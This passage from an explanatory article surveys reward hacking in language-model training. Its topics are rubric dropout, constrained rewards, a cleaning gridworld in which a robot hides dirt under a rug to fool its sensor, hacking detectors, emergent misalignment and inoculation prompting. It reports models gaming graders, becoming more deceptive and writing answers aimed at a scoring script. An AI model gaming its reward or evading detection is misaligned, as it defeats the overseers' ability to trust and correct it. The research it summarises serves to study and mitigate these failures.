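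Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent on medical questions around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training grader kept rising, to 72 per cent. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over the last third of training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science questions. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout, and the smallest model got no benefit on medical questions from dropping half the criteria.

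Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward tidy structure and the program independently drops each one half the time, it drops all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

*MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric's criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes. It also tests the grader by deleting the passage that should have earned a credit. Sometimes the grader still gives the credit, and removing it can be enough to turn an answer that training encourages into one it discourages.

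### Limits instead of penalties

Every reward described so far adds its parts together, so a chatbot can make up for a false statement with enough warmth or detail. A *constraint* prevents this by setting a limit that the chatbot must meet however high its reward is. For example, the chatbot might have to maximise its reward while keeping the share of its answers that contain a false claim to 1 per cent or less.

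Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tests a related idea on a very small scale. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It is supposed to carry the dirt to a bin, but its sensor counts only how many cells don't look dirty. The robot can satisfy the sensor by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it. Osei defines a cost of 1 for each of these, which gives an exact identity:

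$$\text{proxy reward} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}$$

Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor adds 1 to the proxy reward. It also adds 1 to the true reward if the robot delivered it, and 1 to the cost if not, so the proxy reward equals the true reward plus the cost. If something stopped the robot whenever its cost reached a limit $K$, the true reward could never fall more than $K$ below the proxy reward.

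Osei didn't test such a limit, but instead subtracted a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost from the ordinary reward. The experiment also used potential-based shaping to help the robot find the dirt. The agent trained with the penalty delivered two units of dirt and covered none, while an agent trained without it covered two and delivered none.

According to the text, the second agent neither covered nor abandoned dirt, but the figures contradict this. Its proxy reward was 3, its true reward 2 and its cost 1, and since it covered nothing, it must have ended the run holding a unit it had never delivered. Discounting may explain why, since it weakens a delayed penalty but would not weaken a real limit. Picking up dirt earns 1 immediately, while the penalty arrives only at the end of the 40 steps. At Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is at least 14 steps away counts for less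 than 1, so the agent still gains by picking up dirt it won't deliver.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. When an earlier version of the program accidentally overwrote those demonstrations, the agent's true performance drifted back towards the first agent's, so the demonstrations evidently accounted for much of the improvement.

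A constraint on a chatbot has two further problems. First, nobody can list every way a chatbot could exploit its reward, whereas Osei could list every way of fooling the sensor. A program that detects false claims or manipulation is itself a proxy that the chatbot can learn to fool. Second, a limit on bad behaviour doesn't require any good behaviour, so a robot can satisfy it by standing still and a chatbot can satisfy it by refusing every request.

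### Testing the reward before training

A developer can look for mistakes in a reward by scoring deliberately bad behaviour before training starts. Osei did this by comparing two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt averaged a sensor score of 24.0, and the one that cleaned honestly averaged 23.9, so the sensor score did not favour cleaning over covering. Brown and colleagues used an idle Breakout player for the same kind of check, although they ran it after training.

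For a chatbot, the test answers might be padded, flattering, confidently wrong or full of stock warnings. The deletion test in *MetaRubric* is another example. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses adversarial answers to impossible tasks, so any answer that appears to succeed should lose marks. *RubricArmor*'s own method repairs faults in rubrics before reinforcement learning begins, so developers can combine it with dropout or a limit on divergence.

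Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that such tests are informative. They measured five candidate graders against the panel beforehand, and the two they chose for training ended up in the expected order. The direction of a grader's mistakes matters as much as their number, because training reinforces whatever earns undeserved credit. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly withheld credit for only 1 per cent of medical criteria but gave undeserved credit for 37.1 per cent.

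The grader's error rate before training still understates the problem. GPT-4o-mini initially gave undeserved credit on about a tenth of all medical criteria, but by the end of training the panel rejected almost two-thirds of its new credits. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first is a share of all criteria and the second is a share of new credits. But errors rose because training pushes the model toward answers that get undeserved credit, so such answers turn up more often than in an ordinary sample.

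Developers therefore also need to watch for exploitation during training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside judge. The chatbot writes answers with access to the rubric, and a program measures how likely the chatbot would have been to write them without it. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

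Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built automatic detectors for 15 environments, including Breakout and Space Invaders. On episodes that experts had labelled, the detectors found 81.7 per cent of the hacking, and 78.4 per cent of the episodes they flagged did involve hacking. A larger share of their alarms would be false if hacking were rarer. It occurred in 21.3 per cent of the labelled episodes, and if it had occurred in only 1 per cent, about 12 per cent of the alarms would have been correct. Some of the detectors also compare the reward with a known true objective, which a conversation doesn't have, and Shihab and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade detection.

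### When exploiting a reward leads to other misbehaviour

A flawed reward may cause harm beyond the task. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can then behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported this in a model that had learned to exploit its rewards in the company's production reinforcement learning.

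They also found that the wording of the training prompts mattered. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a statement to the prompt that makes the behaviour acceptable, for example that exploiting the reward is allowed in this coding task. The model may still learn the exploit, but training is less likely to teach it that it is the kind of assistant that cheats. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting at Anthropic substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour. Ordinary RLHF afterwards was less reliable, because the model still misbehaved in some contexts.

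Misbehaviour spreads further in some experiments than in others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines two OpenAI models that had learned to hack rewards in programming tasks. Neither gave any misaligned answers on the main test, but both became more deceptive on most of three other tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that trained on harmless examples of reward hacking, then found new hacks in new settings and in some cases misbehaved more broadly.

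Dubiński and colleagues tested whether inoculation removes the problem or hides it. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that told it to. When the training answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, the trained model behaved well under a prompt with a similar form and under one with the opposite meaning. But under the exact training prompt, 11.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When the training answers came from another model, the figure was 21.6 per cent.

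Mixing in good examples had a similar weakness. GPT-4o trained on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful answers gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on standard questions, but 25 per cent of the time when a prompt asked it to format its answers like code. The models in these experiments were fine-tuned on bad examples and did not learn by exploiting a reward, so the results show what can go wrong with inoculation but not how often it does in RLHF. In a separate study on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic adds that it may be hard to tell in advance which wording will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

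Timing matters when repairing a reward, because correcting it after the chatbot has learned an exploit removes the incentive but may not remove what the chatbot has learned from the exploit. A standard test may not reveal what remains.

### Whether patching a reward ever finishes

Researchers disagree about whether repeated patches bring a reward closer to what people want or just replace one exploit with another. Optimists argue that a reward needs to be right only about behaviour the chatbot can reach. If training keeps the chatbot close to a reference model and people keep judging its current behaviour, each patch removes one of a limited number of nearby exploits. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts steady gains from further rounds, and Mahmoud and colleagues' better grader removed most of the undeserved credit.

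The pessimistic case starts with Skalse and colleagues' proof that almost every proxy is hackable, which no realistic number of patches will change. The survey of reward hacking in large models concludes that reward hacking can persist when the exploit changes form. This happened in the rubric experiments, where the stronger grader closed many loopholes but the model still gained reward by adding claims, because the rubrics barely covered accuracy or relevance.

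Hacking can be possible without being likely, so the proof doesn't resolve the disagreement. That depends more on whether the optimization pressure on the reward stays the same. With one chatbot and a fixed limit on how much training can change it, each patch should add to the protection from earlier ones. If developers use each improvement in the reward to train harder, or apply the old reward to a more capable model, the chatbot produces answers that nobody has compared. Gao and colleagues said in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for models that could. By 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues were testing models that read a scoring script and wrote answers to satisfy it.

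The evidence for convergence also depends on how the result is judged. Gao, Aouad, Mahmoud, Yang and their colleagues all used larger language models to judge quality. A reward that agrees more with such a model after every patch may be getting closer to what users need, or only to what the model rates highly.
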